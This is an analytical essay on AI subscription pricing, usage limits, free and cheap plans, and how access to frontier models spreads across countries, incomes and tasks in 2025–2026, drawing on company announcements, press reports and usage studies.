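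For these two companies, cost is the most convincing explanation. A credit pool passes nearly all of a request's cost on to the subscriber, because someone who picks a model that costs five times as much gets about a fifth as much use. The anger also suggests that many customers had not realised how much their requests cost while they paid a flat fee, although they had another reason to feel cheated, because the same work cost far less on Anthropic's own plans, as the previous section's figures show.

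### OpenAI's changing limits

On July 12, 2026, OpenAI temporarily lifted the five-hour usage limit on Codex and ChatGPT Work for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers, leaving only the weekly limit. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads both products, announced the change, along with a free reset of everyone's usage and changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol use less of the allowance. The five-hour limit returned for Plus subscribers on August 25.

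*OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*, by Mendes, quotes two reasons Sottiaux gave for the limit. The limit would "smoothen the load on our compute", which would let OpenAI keep the weekly allowance generous. It would also stop casual users from accidentally using up a week's allowance in one sitting.

Limiting how many messages subscribers can send within a few hours can reduce the number of chips a company needs. If 1,000 subscribers can each send 100 messages a week, they could send all 100,000 on Monday morning, and the company would need enough chips for that. If each can send only 20 messages in five hours, the most they could send in that time is 20,000, so the company needs a fifth as many chips at the peak. Subscribers can still send 100 messages a week each, but not all in one working day.

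Sottiaux's second reason is weaker, because an on-screen warning could have prevented accidents without forcing anyone to wait. The load on the chips also cannot fully explain why OpenAI exempted the $100 and $200 plans from the limit, since their subscribers can use much more. Plus subscribers may be so numerous that they put more load on the chips in total, or OpenAI may have wanted another selling point for its more expensive plans.

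The launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 put far more pressure on the system. A week later, OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers, even though it had expanded its computing power 9.5-fold since 2023 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). Existing subscribers kept the plan. OpenAI went on selling its cheaper plans and the API, so it evidently still had chips for customers who would pay list prices, but it could not afford more heavy users on a flat fee.

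Sottiaux blamed the shortage of computing power on the load from subscribers to the $200 plan. This is much more plausible than the explanation suggested by the headline of *ChatGPT Pro 20X紧急停售，算力都拿去解千禧年难题了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, which asks whether the computing power had gone into solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. OpenAI had just published its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, and the article puts the computing cost at several million dollars. That is too little to explain a shortage, since OpenAI's costs in 2025 averaged about $93 million a day.

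OpenAI reopened the plan on September 29 with half the Work and Codex allowance. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, it launched its $500 plan the same day and promised not to bring back the five-hour limit on the $200 one. After a one-month grace period, the smaller allowance would have doubled the cost of each task for existing subscribers who used all of their old allowance, while those who used less than half of it would have lost nothing.

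OpenAI said on its help page that the new allowance reflected its "increasingly efficient models". If a model needs half as many tokens for the same job, half the allowance covers the same amount of work. But more efficient models would also have justified cutting the allowances on the $20 and $100 plans, and OpenAI did not cut those.

Pricing may have been another motive for halving the $200 plan's allowance. Under the old multiples, that plan offered twenty times the usage of Plus, so a Plus-sized allowance cost $10, compared with $20 on the $100 plan. Halving the allowance would have made the two plans equally good value, if the old multiples still applied, and given the heaviest users a reason to consider the $500 plan. A chip shortage could have led to the same decision, since the same hardware could then support twice as many subscribers who used their full allowance.

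OpenAI dropped the cut on October 29, the last day of the grace period. It gave everyone on the $200 plan the larger allowance and doubled the allowances on the $100 and $500 plans and on premium Business seats, but gave Plus subscribers nothing. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) attributes the reversal to customers' complaints, and Sottiaux's announcement did thank them for their "kind feedback". OpenAI needed enough chips to provide the larger allowances, but it never said whether new ones had arrived.

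### Did the hardware become more expensive?

When they announced these changes, Anthropic cited capacity and demand, and OpenAI cited load and efficiency. Neither blamed the price of chips, memory or electricity. Their explanations may be incomplete, but the limited evidence on hardware costs is consistent with them.

Anthropic's spending on short-term computing shows that extra chips were expensive in the third quarter. But the company usually arranges capacity well in advance, so most of the chips it used in 2026 probably cost what it had agreed to pay in 2025 or earlier. Higher rental prices raise the cost only of additional chips, just as expensive memory raises the price only of new servers.

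The price of electricity matters even less. A megawatt of computing that runs all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $700,000 at $80 each. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that even subscribers bring in around $18 million per megawatt, presumably in a year. Electricity would then cost about 4 percent of that revenue, so doubling its price could not justify halving anyone's allowance. A company can still run short of computing power if it can't get an electricity connection for a new data centre, whatever the electricity costs.

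Token prices also give reason to doubt that rising costs were the main cause. Anthropic and OpenAI each charged 20 percent less per token for their November flagships than for the versions they released in September. Companies whose average costs were rising quickly would have had little reason to lower their prices. A sudden rise in demand better explains the promotion Anthropic kept extending in July and OpenAI's halt in September, because both followed within weeks of a major launch and mainly affected flat-fee customers.

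### How far competition protects subscribers

The usual objection is that competition limits how much of the shortage companies can pass on to customers. A subscriber can move to a rival in minutes, so a company that tightens its plans alone risks losing customers. One sign of this is that Anthropic withdrew cuts under pressure from OpenAI's free resets, although Megalaa and colleagues link to three announcements without saying how large the cuts would have been.

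Fable is the best-documented case. On July 12, the day OpenAI lifted its five-hour limit, Willison wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long Anthropic's subscribers would keep Fable. Six days later, Anthropic announced that Max would include Fable permanently. The pressure may have worked in the other direction in October. SemiAnalysis reported on October 5 that Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's, and OpenAI cancelled its cut before the end of the month. The timing is consistent with a connection but doesn't prove that one led to the other.

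Competition does not increase the supply of chips during a shortage, so a company that keeps a generous plan has to take computing power from other uses or rent more. Anthropic may have absorbed part of the cost of keeping Fable on Max, since its total spending on computing rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third. But that spending includes training, which could account for the whole increase.

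The protection was also uneven. Anthropic made concessions to subscribers who paid $100 or more but moved $20 subscribers to credits. OpenAI raised the allowances on its Pro plans and left Plus unchanged. Both companies had the most to lose if their highest-paying customers left, and those customers were also the most likely to influence what their employers bought.

Switching is harder when several companies are short of chips at once. On July 19, the last day Claude Pro included Fable, Moonshot announced that it had stopped selling new consumer subscriptions to its Kimi models because requests for Kimi K3 had reached the limit of its hardware, according to Huxiu. Claude subscribers could still switch to OpenAI that day, but two months later OpenAI's large flat-fee plan, priced at $200, was closed as well.

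## How pricing affects the speed at which use spreads

The cuts and closed plans of 2026 mainly affected people who pay for AI, but most users pay nothing. Free users' access depends on which model a company gives away, how much they can use it, and how long after the first paying customers they get it.

### Breadth, depth and lag

Diffusion, the spread of use, has three parts, and a change in price can move them in different directions. Breadth is the number of people who use a model. Depth is how much each of them uses it. Lag is the time a capability takes to get from its first paid release to a free plan.

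Total use equals breadth (the number of users) multiplied by average depth (use per person), so when a company has no spare chips, one can rise only if the other falls. For example, suppose a company can run 10 million long tasks a week and has 1 million subscribers who run ten each. It opens a free plan that allows one task a week, 4 million people join, and it cuts subscribers to six tasks each to make room. Breadth rises fivefold, and average depth falls from ten tasks to two.

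The 80 percent fall in the average overstates what anyone lost. Subscribers run 40 percent fewer tasks, and the rest of the fall comes from adding people who use very little. If the company had bought more chips instead of cutting subscribers' use, the average would still have dropped to 2.8. Falling use per person is therefore weak evidence that limits have become tighter.

Limits can also reduce use by people who never reach them. *Is Compute the New Airtime?* compares AI allowances with prepaid mobile data, which led people on low incomes to go online in short, careful bursts. Donner, who wrote the paper, expects many people to ration AI in the same way. The comparison draws on research about phones and does not measure chatbot use, but it gives a reason to expect less use under a visible meter than under a flat fee.

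### How long a capability takes to become free

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, to subscribers on September 12, 2024. On January 31, 2025, it let free users try a smaller one, o3-mini, by pressing a button. ChatGPT began to apply reasoning to free users' harder questions automatically on August 7, 2025, with the launch of GPT-5. Free users therefore got reasoning 141 days after subscribers if optional access counts, or 329 days after if only automatic use does. Fortune (2025) described GPT-5 as the first reasoning model open to free users, but o3-mini was already available to them, though few had pressed the button to use it.

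A capability can also reach free users through a different model. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, its flagship at the time, on November 24, 2025, and made Sonnet 4.6 the default model on its free plan on February 17, 2026. Anthropic reported scores of 80.9 percent for Opus and 79.6 percent for Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. On that one test, free users had access to nearly the same performance 85 days after the flagship's launch, although they could run far fewer tasks than a paying programmer would need.

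| Capability | First paid release | Arrival on a free plan | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at OpenAI, chosen by hand | September 12, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | 141 days |
| Reasoning at OpenAI, applied automatically | September 12, 2024 | August 7, 2025 | 329 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | The same day, with a cap | None |
| Roughly Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified | November 24, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 85 days |
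| Claude Fable 5 or a later Fable | June 9, 2026 | Not by December 5, 2026 | At least 179 days |

An average of these lags should include those that have not ended, such as Fable's, because leaving them out would make free access look faster than it is. GPT-6 Astra's lag is also unfinished, since subscribers have had the model since September and free users still do not have it.

The table has too few cases to show a trend, but it shows how much depends on the seller's choice. In 2025 OpenAI put its flagship on the free plan the day it launched, but in 2026 it kept its next generation off that plan. GPT-6 Astra also costs far more per token than OpenAI's 2025 flagships did, so giving it away would be much more expensive.

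### GPT-5 and the automatic choice of model

GPT-5 came with a router, software that sent each request either to a quick model or to a slower one that reasoned first. Users could also trigger the slower model by asking GPT-5 to think hard. The Verge Today reported that free users had an undisclosed cap, after which they got a smaller "mini" version.

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 percent to 24 percent among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

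Before this, Plus subscribers were at least seven times as likely as free users to use reasoning on a given day. Afterwards they were about 3.4 times as likely, but the gap in percentage points had grown from just over 6 to 17.

Free users probably made up most of the new users of reasoning models because there are so many of them. In February 2026 ChatGPT had about 17 free users for every subscriber. In a group of 1,000 Plus subscribers and 17,000 free users, the number using reasoning models each day would have risen from 70 to 240 among subscribers and from fewer than 170 to 1,190 among free users. The real difference between the groups was smaller if, as seems likely, Altman's percentages cover only people who opened ChatGPT on a given day and subscribers open it more often.

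Price explains very little of the increase in the use of reasoning models. Plus cost $20 before and after the launch, and its subscribers could already select a reasoning model, yet the share who used one more than tripled. Free users paid nothing before or after. After the launch, users in both groups no longer had to know that reasoning existed and go looking for it. Curiosity in launch week must also have contributed, as did OpenAI's removal of older models that people had been using instead, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the router.

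The launch also traded depth of use for breadth. According to Fast Company (2025), OpenAI sharply reduced the limits for Plus subscribers as it opened reasoning to everyone. Altman published the usage figures while explaining why. On August 12, Çelebi (2025) reported in *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* that OpenAI had raised the reasoning limits for both free and paying users after complaints.

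On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to a reasoning model, 126 days after introducing the feature on the free plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. In the release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, OpenAI presented the change as a way to "maximise choice" because users could still select Thinking from a menu. They had a similar option before GPT-5, but fewer than 1 percent used it on a typical day.

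Cost is one obvious motive for the change, and the headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents it as the main one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points to users' impatience, because people expect good software to be fast and a model that reasons keeps them waiting. A quick default addresses both problems, so the change doesn't show which mattered more.

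OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of free users who used reasoning after December. The share almost certainly fell, though it may have stayed above its level before GPT-5 because some users had probably learned to choose Thinking. A comparison of plan features would not have shown these changes in use, since free accounts had access to reasoning before GPT-5, during the router's four months, and after OpenAI withdrew it.

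In August 2026, OpenAI lifted the cap on free text chats. Free users can now chat much more, but only with Luna, a model well below the flagship in capability.

### What advertising can pay for

Advertising lets a company recover the cost of free use from someone other than the user, but it is likely to spread the use of small models much more than that of flagships. At the list prices used earlier, fifty fairly long requests a day would cost $4.80 a month with GPT-5.6 Luna and $180 with Claude Fable 5.2. If serving them costs a quarter of the list price, advertisers would have to pay $1.20 a month to cover such a user on Luna and $45 on Fable. A popular application could plausibly earn $1.20 a month per user from advertising, but $45 is more than twice the price of a Plus subscription.

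OpenAI extended ads in ChatGPT to India in August 2026. According to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, logged-in adults on the Free plan and the paid Go plan see labelled ads below the answers, while Plus and the more expensive plans remain ad-free.

Advertisers don't most want to reach the people who most need free access. Donner suggests that ads work best with users who have enough money to be worth advertising to but not enough to pay for an ad-free plan. In a poor country, ads may bring in too little to cover the cost of running even a small model, and the company would then have to fund the rest from its other business.

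Google and Meta have an advantage in spreading AI use because they already sell advertising on a huge scale and can put AI into search or WhatsApp, where people may use it without choosing a plan. But Meta began testing paid AI subscriptions at $7.99 to $19.99 a month in May 2026. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) takes this as a sign that Meta sees limits to what advertising can fund.

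### Plans for less than $10

A $20 monthly plan costs $240 a year, which is about 0.3 percent of GDP per person in the United States and roughly 8 percent in India. A price that most American office workers can easily afford is therefore out of reach for most Indians. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month (less than $5), or about 2 percent of GDP per person over a year. By the time it announced a free year for Indian users that autumn, OpenAI was selling Go in 89 countries, including Egypt, Indonesia and Madagascar, according to Inc42's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Go Free For Users In India*.

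Competition then lowered prices in rich countries too. In June 2026 Google cut the price of its AI Plus plan from $7.99 to $4.99, and PYMNTS reported that the cut extended a growing price war from emerging markets to the United States.

These plans have come to offer more use rather than a better model. In 2025, Go included extended access to GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched that August as its flagship model. By December 2026, neither Go nor Google's AI Plus offered a better model than the same company's free plan. A subscriber paying $5 or $8 a month can use AI somewhat more but has to wait as long as a free user for a better model.

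### Free years in India, and $1 for an agency

Before OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free in India, hardly any of its users there paid through the app. Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Go Free in India for a Year* reports $3.6 million of in-app purchases between May and August 2025 from more than 29 million downloads, or about 12 cents per download. Even if every purchase had been a single month of Go, fewer than 3 percent of downloads would have led to a payment. Including purchases on the website would raise that figure, but revenue would probably still be small for such a large market.

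Several companies then offered free access at about the same time.

| Offer | Who could get it | Models | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | People in India who signed up from November 4, 2025 | GPT-5 at first, now those of the free plan | One year |
| Perplexity Pro | Customers of Airtel, an Indian mobile operator | A choice of several companies' models | One year |
| Google AI Pro | Eligible customers of Jio, Airtel's main rival | Google's second-best model, as of December 2026 | 18 months |
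| ChatGPT Enterprise | US federal agencies, for $1 each | OpenAI's best general models | One year |

My Mobile India reported that people had to provide a card or an account on UPI, India's instant payment system, to claim the free year of ChatGPT Go. BestMediaInfo's *Free ChatGPT Go in India* (2025) reported that OpenAI also postponed existing subscribers' next bill by twelve months. The year would normally have cost ₹4,788, but the first people to sign up lost automatic reasoning after 37 days, and ads arrived in the tenth month.

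The earliest free years ended on November 4, 2026, and Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warned readers that the plan would renew at ₹399 a month unless they cancelled. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took the offer or how many stayed. Renewals alone would be a poor measure of success, because automatic billing also charges people who forgot to cancel. A better measure would be the number of people still using the plan two or three months after the first charge.

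*ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered a price of ₹99 a month for three months to some subscribers who began to cancel, gave price as the reason and named Gemini as their alternative. That is a quarter of the normal price. OpenAI evidently would rather keep some of these customers at a discount than lose them to Google.

The bundles were potentially much larger. Airtel could offer Perplexity Pro, a subscription to an AI search service, to 360 million customers. Deccan Herald put its value at ₹17,000 a year, though very few of those customers would have paid that much. The 360 million are also the people who could claim the subscription, not those who used it. Adding up each company's users would overstate the number of people using AI, because a customer who claims Perplexity Pro and also has Go and Gemini for free would be counted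 three times.

The offers to the US government, unlike the Indian ones, included the best models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that any agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Anthropic matched the $1 price for Claude, and Google charged 47 cents for Gemini. At the ordinary Business price, seats for 10,000 employees would cost at least $2.4 million a year.

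When a price covers the whole agency, adding a user costs the agency nothing. The remaining obstacles are security approval, data rules and managers' decisions about what staff may use the model for, so an agency could buy access for everyone on the first day and still have few users months later. OpenAI has made similar national agreements for schools, starting with one to supply ChatGPT Edu to Estonia's secondary schools from September 2025. In each case, the number of accounts supplied is a poor measure of how much people use the service, and the price in the second contract will be better evidence of what the buyer thinks it is worth.

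### Use and income across countries

Microsoft publishes the most regular estimates of how widely people use generative AI in each country. It estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used any generative AI product during a given period. It bases this on activity on its own platforms and adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the figures up to March, and *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), an article in the newspaper البيان, gives the second-quarter figures. Global North and Global South here correspond roughly to richer and poorer countries.

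| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) is subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", and the gap between richer and poorer countries has grown in percentage points at every measurement. But the number of users per head has grown by about a quarter in both groups since early 2025, from a lower starting point in the poorer countries, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. The year of cheap plans and free offers therefore did not visibly help poorer countries catch up, although they might have fallen further behind without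 it.

OpenAI's own research found in 2025 that ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. ChatGPT started from almost nothing in the poorest countries, so its adoption could grow that quickly there even while the ratio for all AI products stayed the same.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, roughly combines how many people use Claude with how much each person uses it. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so 1 means average use per working-age person. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. India was still among the countries with the most total Claude use because of its large population.

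Anthropic found that countries with 1 percent higher GDP per person had 0.7 percent more use of Claude per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another per person would use Claude about five times as much per person. Anthropic found the same relationship in the January 2026 edition of its report, with no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use ones were pulling away. Anthropic (2026) also reported that coursework took up the largest share of use in the poorest countries, while personal use was most common in rich ones.

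Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that the relationship between GDP per capita and adoption does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. A line fitted through every country can slope upwards mainly because the richest and poorest are far apart. If income matters little in middle-income countries, a fee that is hard to afford probably isn't the main thing holding back adoption there.

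Among rich countries, too, something other than price must affect how many people use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft estimated that 73.3 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 64.3 percent in Singapore and 33 percent in the United States. The American share was the lowest of the three even though Americans have high incomes and were usually the first to be offered each new plan.

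### Connectivity, language and law

Much of the gap in AI use between North and South reflects internet access rather than the price of AI. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1 percent in the North and 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing the first-quarter figures for AI use by these shares implies that about 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South use AI. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 7, and the ratio of North to South falls from 1.79 to 1.30. Digital skills, which are also less common in the South, might account for part of the remaining gap.

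Price, as well as technology, affects the first 5 points. Many people are offline because a phone or mobile data costs too much, and OpenAI and Google don't set those prices. A free chatbot is no use to these people until someone else makes it cheaper to get online.

South Korea is the best evidence that better language support speeds the spread of AI. The share of people using AI there rose by 43 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 18 percent worldwide, and reached 40.6 percent by June. Microsoft links the surge to GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. The same launch gave free users automatic reasoning, but OpenAI did this everywhere, so it cannot alone explain why South Korea's growth was more than twice the world's. A national policy or a wave of publicity could still explain the difference.

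Use in Japan grew by 34 percent over the same period, and Microsoft gives similar reasons. The accuracy of OpenAI's models on a broad test of knowledge in Japanese had risen from about 50 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80 percent with GPT-4o. That improvement makes the same free plan far more valuable to someone who works in Japanese. Lower prices and better performance in a language can both increase use, so a study that looked only at prices would overstate their effect.

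Legal restrictions can affect use more than price or income. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran, so low use of Claude there is not evidence of what people can afford. Microsoft counts use of any company's AI products, so its list of the fastest-growing countries still includes Iran and Russia. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) describes estimates for both countries, and for parts of China, as especially uncertain.

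The data are also limited for many of the poorest countries. Where Microsoft has too little information about a country, it uses the regional average, which Our World in Data notes affects many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Several therefore have identical estimates, so comparing them cannot show whether income or price has an effect.

### What a causal estimate would need

None of these figures shows how many more people would use a model if it cost less. Anthropic's figure of 0.7 measures how use varies with national income, and rich countries differ from poor ones in nearly every other way that matters for AI. To estimate the effect of price, a researcher needs two otherwise similar groups that are offered the same model at different prices.

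India's free year comes fairly close to a clean test of the effect of price. OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free there while still charging for it in other countries, so a researcher could compare the change in use in India with the change in a country such as Indonesia. If use rose by 4 points in India and 3 in Indonesia, the estimated effect would be 1 point. But Airtel and Jio were giving away rival products in India during the same months, so the estimate would combine the effects of all the offers. OpenAI had also chosen India because it expected the market to grow, so some of the extra growth might have happened anyway. The product changed along with its price, too, since by December 2025 Go no longer reasoned automatically.

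A company could get a much cleaner answer from its own customers. OpenAI could show the ₹99 offer to a random selection of departing Go subscribers, then compare how many in each group were still using ChatGPT six months later, and how much. It would also need to know whether those who left had stopped using AI or switched to Gemini, because only those who stopped reduce breadth. Even then, the result would apply to people who had already signed up, given payment details and used the plan for a year. It would be weak evidence about Indians who had never tried a chatbot, whom a free offer has to reach to increase breadth.

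## Which people and which tasks reach the top models

A free offer can bring people to AI for the first time, but in December 2026 none of the three companies included its flagship in a free plan. Whether a flagship is used for a task depends on whether someone thinks the better result is worth the extra money and whether they or their employer can afford it.

### When a better model is worth its price

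A customer who pays by the token gains from using a flagship only if the improvement is worth more than the extra cost. Let V be the value of a correct result, p the flagship's chance of producing one and q the cheaper model's chance. If the flagship costs d more per attempt, it is the better buy when

V > d / (p − q).

In Moon's mathematics test, Claude Fable 5 solved all thirty problems at 21.6 cents each, while GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at about 2.3 cents an attempt. Fable cost 19.3 cents more per problem and solved one more problem in every fifteen, so it was worth using if a correct answer was worth more than about $2.90. Thirty problems are too few to establish either success rate. Someone who earns $60 an hour makes $2.90 in about three minutes, while someone who earns $3 an hour needs almost an hour. If a wrong answer would also do damage, the cost of that damage counts toward the $2.90,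 so Fable is worth using even for less valuable answers.

People with more money will therefore use a flagship for less important things. Suppose a schoolteacher in India wants a program that arranges the timetable for 600 pupils, and an American executive wants one that catalogues a wine collection. Each program takes about $27 of tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, the same as the deep programming task described earlier. That is about three hours' worth of GDP per person in the United States and more than three days' worth in India, so the executive pays without much thought while the teacher keeps doing the timetable by hand.

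Willingness to pay depends on how much money someone has as well as how useful the result would be. It also leaves out benefits to other people, such as the 600 pupils, unless those people or an institution acting for them share the cost. The teacher would get the program if the school had a budget for it. When an employer pays, a worker's own income matters much less, but the employer decides which work deserves the best model.

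Subscribers who pay a flat fee can use a flagship model for simple tasks, such as planning dinner, at no extra charge. Only those who expect to reach their usage limit have a reason to save it for harder work.

### Which tasks get the better models

Developers using OpenRouter in late 2025 chose more capable models for programming and science than for trivia and translation. Demirer and colleagues averaged the capability scores of the models used for each kind of work between November 7 and December 6, weighted by use. Programming had the highest average at 0.51, followed by science at 0.47, while trivia averaged 0.37 and translation 0.32. Role-play, in which people write interactive fiction with a model, also relied on models well below the frontier.

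The best model available scored above 0.7, but only about a tenth of all tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or more. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many applications the best models' extra ability doesn't justify their price. Habit may explain some of the gap, since developers had not yet moved trivia and marketing work to the latest version of the model they already favoured.

The prices that developers paid are a poor guide to how much the work mattered. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results), almost nine times the 16 cents they paid for legal work. Translation averaged 17 cents. Legal documents can be long, which gives developers a reason to look for cheap input, and one large application can dominate the average for a small category. These figures come from API customers and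 predate Fable and Astra.

Firms that bought models through Azure mostly used the same model for easy and hard tasks. In Microsoft's records for June 2025, slightly more than half of these firms used only one model, down from more than three quarters in mid-2023. Most of the others put over 90 percent of their use through a single model. These firms may also have bought models elsewhere.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not near the frontier, seemed to add new use without taking much from other popular models. These launches suggest that the better model mostly improved work customers were already paying for, while the cheaper one brought new work to OpenRouter. But Demirer and colleagues compared only the 20 days before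 and after each launch, and a new application that arrived in the same weeks could have produced a similar pattern.

Anthropic's own data show that its best models were modestly more likely to be used for better-paid kinds of work. Anthropic (2026) matched February 2026 conversations to occupations and used each occupation's average US wage to measure the task's value. For every extra $10 of hourly wage, the share of conversations that used Opus, then its most capable class of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points in the Claude.ai chat application and 2.8 points on the API. Opus's share was therefore about 6 points higher in chat and 11 points higher on the API for tasks from an $80-an-hour job than for tasks from a $40-an-hour job.

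People may be more careful when they pay for every token, which would explain that difference. But it could also arise because a program that calls the API can easily switch models between steps, whereas people in chat had to switch away from Sonnet, the default. The wage also describes the job that a task belongs to, not the person who asked, so a student who debugs a program counts as a software developer.

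On Claude.ai, 34 percent of software developers' tasks used Opus, compared with 12 percent of tutors' tasks. The gap was much smaller among paying users, who used Opus for 55 percent of computing and mathematics tasks and 45 percent of education tasks. The first two figures probably include free users, who could not choose Opus. If so, the difference between programming and tutoring reflects who had a paid plan more than how subscribers divided their tasks between models.

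By the spring, the product a person used mattered even more. Anthropic (2026) later found that Opus handled 54 percent of sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, but only 10 percent of conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work.

A typical work conversation from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third, but there were large exceptions. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. An important question about medicines may need only a short answer, so even someone with little money might be able to pay by the token to ask a flagship model.

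### How strongly use responds to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use that goes with a one percent change in price. It is normally negative, but economists often drop the minus sign. At an elasticity of one, a price cut leaves customers' total spending unchanged because they buy proportionally more. Above one, their total spending rises. It would be a case of the Jevons paradox if cheaper computation led people to use so much more AI that total use of computing power rose.

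Demirer and colleagues looked for this effect in open-weight models that several companies host at different prices. Every host of a model runs essentially the same software, so differences in model quality can't explain why one host gets more business. The economists compared each host's daily tokens with its price, allowing for its speed, response time and the length of text it accepted, using 32,539 observations that each covered one host, one model and one day.

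A simple comparison gave a price elasticity of 0.55, which is misleading because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, 1.11, also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and for anything that affected a model across all its hosts on a given day, such as bad publicity. Its uncertainty range is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could be above or below one.

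An elasticity of 1.11 means that a host that cuts its price by 10 percent handles about 12 percent more tokens. Much of the increase comes from other hosts. If two hosts each handle 100 million tokens, and one rises to 112 million while the other falls to 90 million, total use grows by only 1 percent. Demirer and colleagues therefore take a figure just above one as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They leave open the possibility of a larger effect over several years, as firms find new uses for cheaper models.

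OpenRouter can choose a host automatically, partly by price, so some of the response may come from its software moving tokens rather than from customers' decisions.

The estimate has little bearing on demand for a flagship. Sellers rarely change a flagship's price, and cloud companies that resell closed models charge nearly the same, so there are no daily price differences to study. A customer who finds Fable too expensive can't switch to a cheaper host, and has to pay, use less or accept a different model.

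The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) uses a million API transcripts from August 2025 to compare how often customers used Claude for different tasks with what those tasks cost. Expensive tasks were more common. For example, computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks, yet made up much more of the use. But after Anthropic controlled for the type of occupation and how people worked with Claude, a task that cost 1 percent more had 0.29 percent less use.

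| | Demirer and colleagues | *Anthropic Economic Index report* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open-weight models on OpenRouter | Claude on Anthropic's API |
| What makes one option cheaper | Another host charges less for the same model | The task needs fewer tokens |
| Elasticity | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Use when the cost is 10 percent lower | About 12 percent more at the cheaper host | About 3 percent more for the cheaper task |

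Anthropic's data don't support its conclusion that cost plays an "immaterial role" in how businesses use AI. The expensive tasks in this study are those that need a lot of text, and they are often more valuable. Occupation accounts for only part of that value, so the true response to cost is probably larger than 0.29. The transcripts also exclude work that nobody sends to Claude because it would cost too much. According to a footnote, Anthropic did not measure how customers respond to rivals' prices.

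Even when a flagship's price really changes, the effect on use can be hard to measure. Anthropic's 20 percent cut in November 2026 came with a new model, Fable 5.2, so any increase in use could reflect the better model as well as the lower price. A price change on an otherwise unchanged model would give a cleaner estimate.

### Why open-weight models have not taken more of the work

Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, so a developer who cared only about price and scores would nearly always choose them. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens is consistently below 30 percent, but in their weekly figures it rises from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then falls back to 25 percent by December. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI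 such as Grok Code Fast 1, which was cheap and fast. Open-weight models therefore seem to have lost share to a low-priced competitor rather than to a flagship model.

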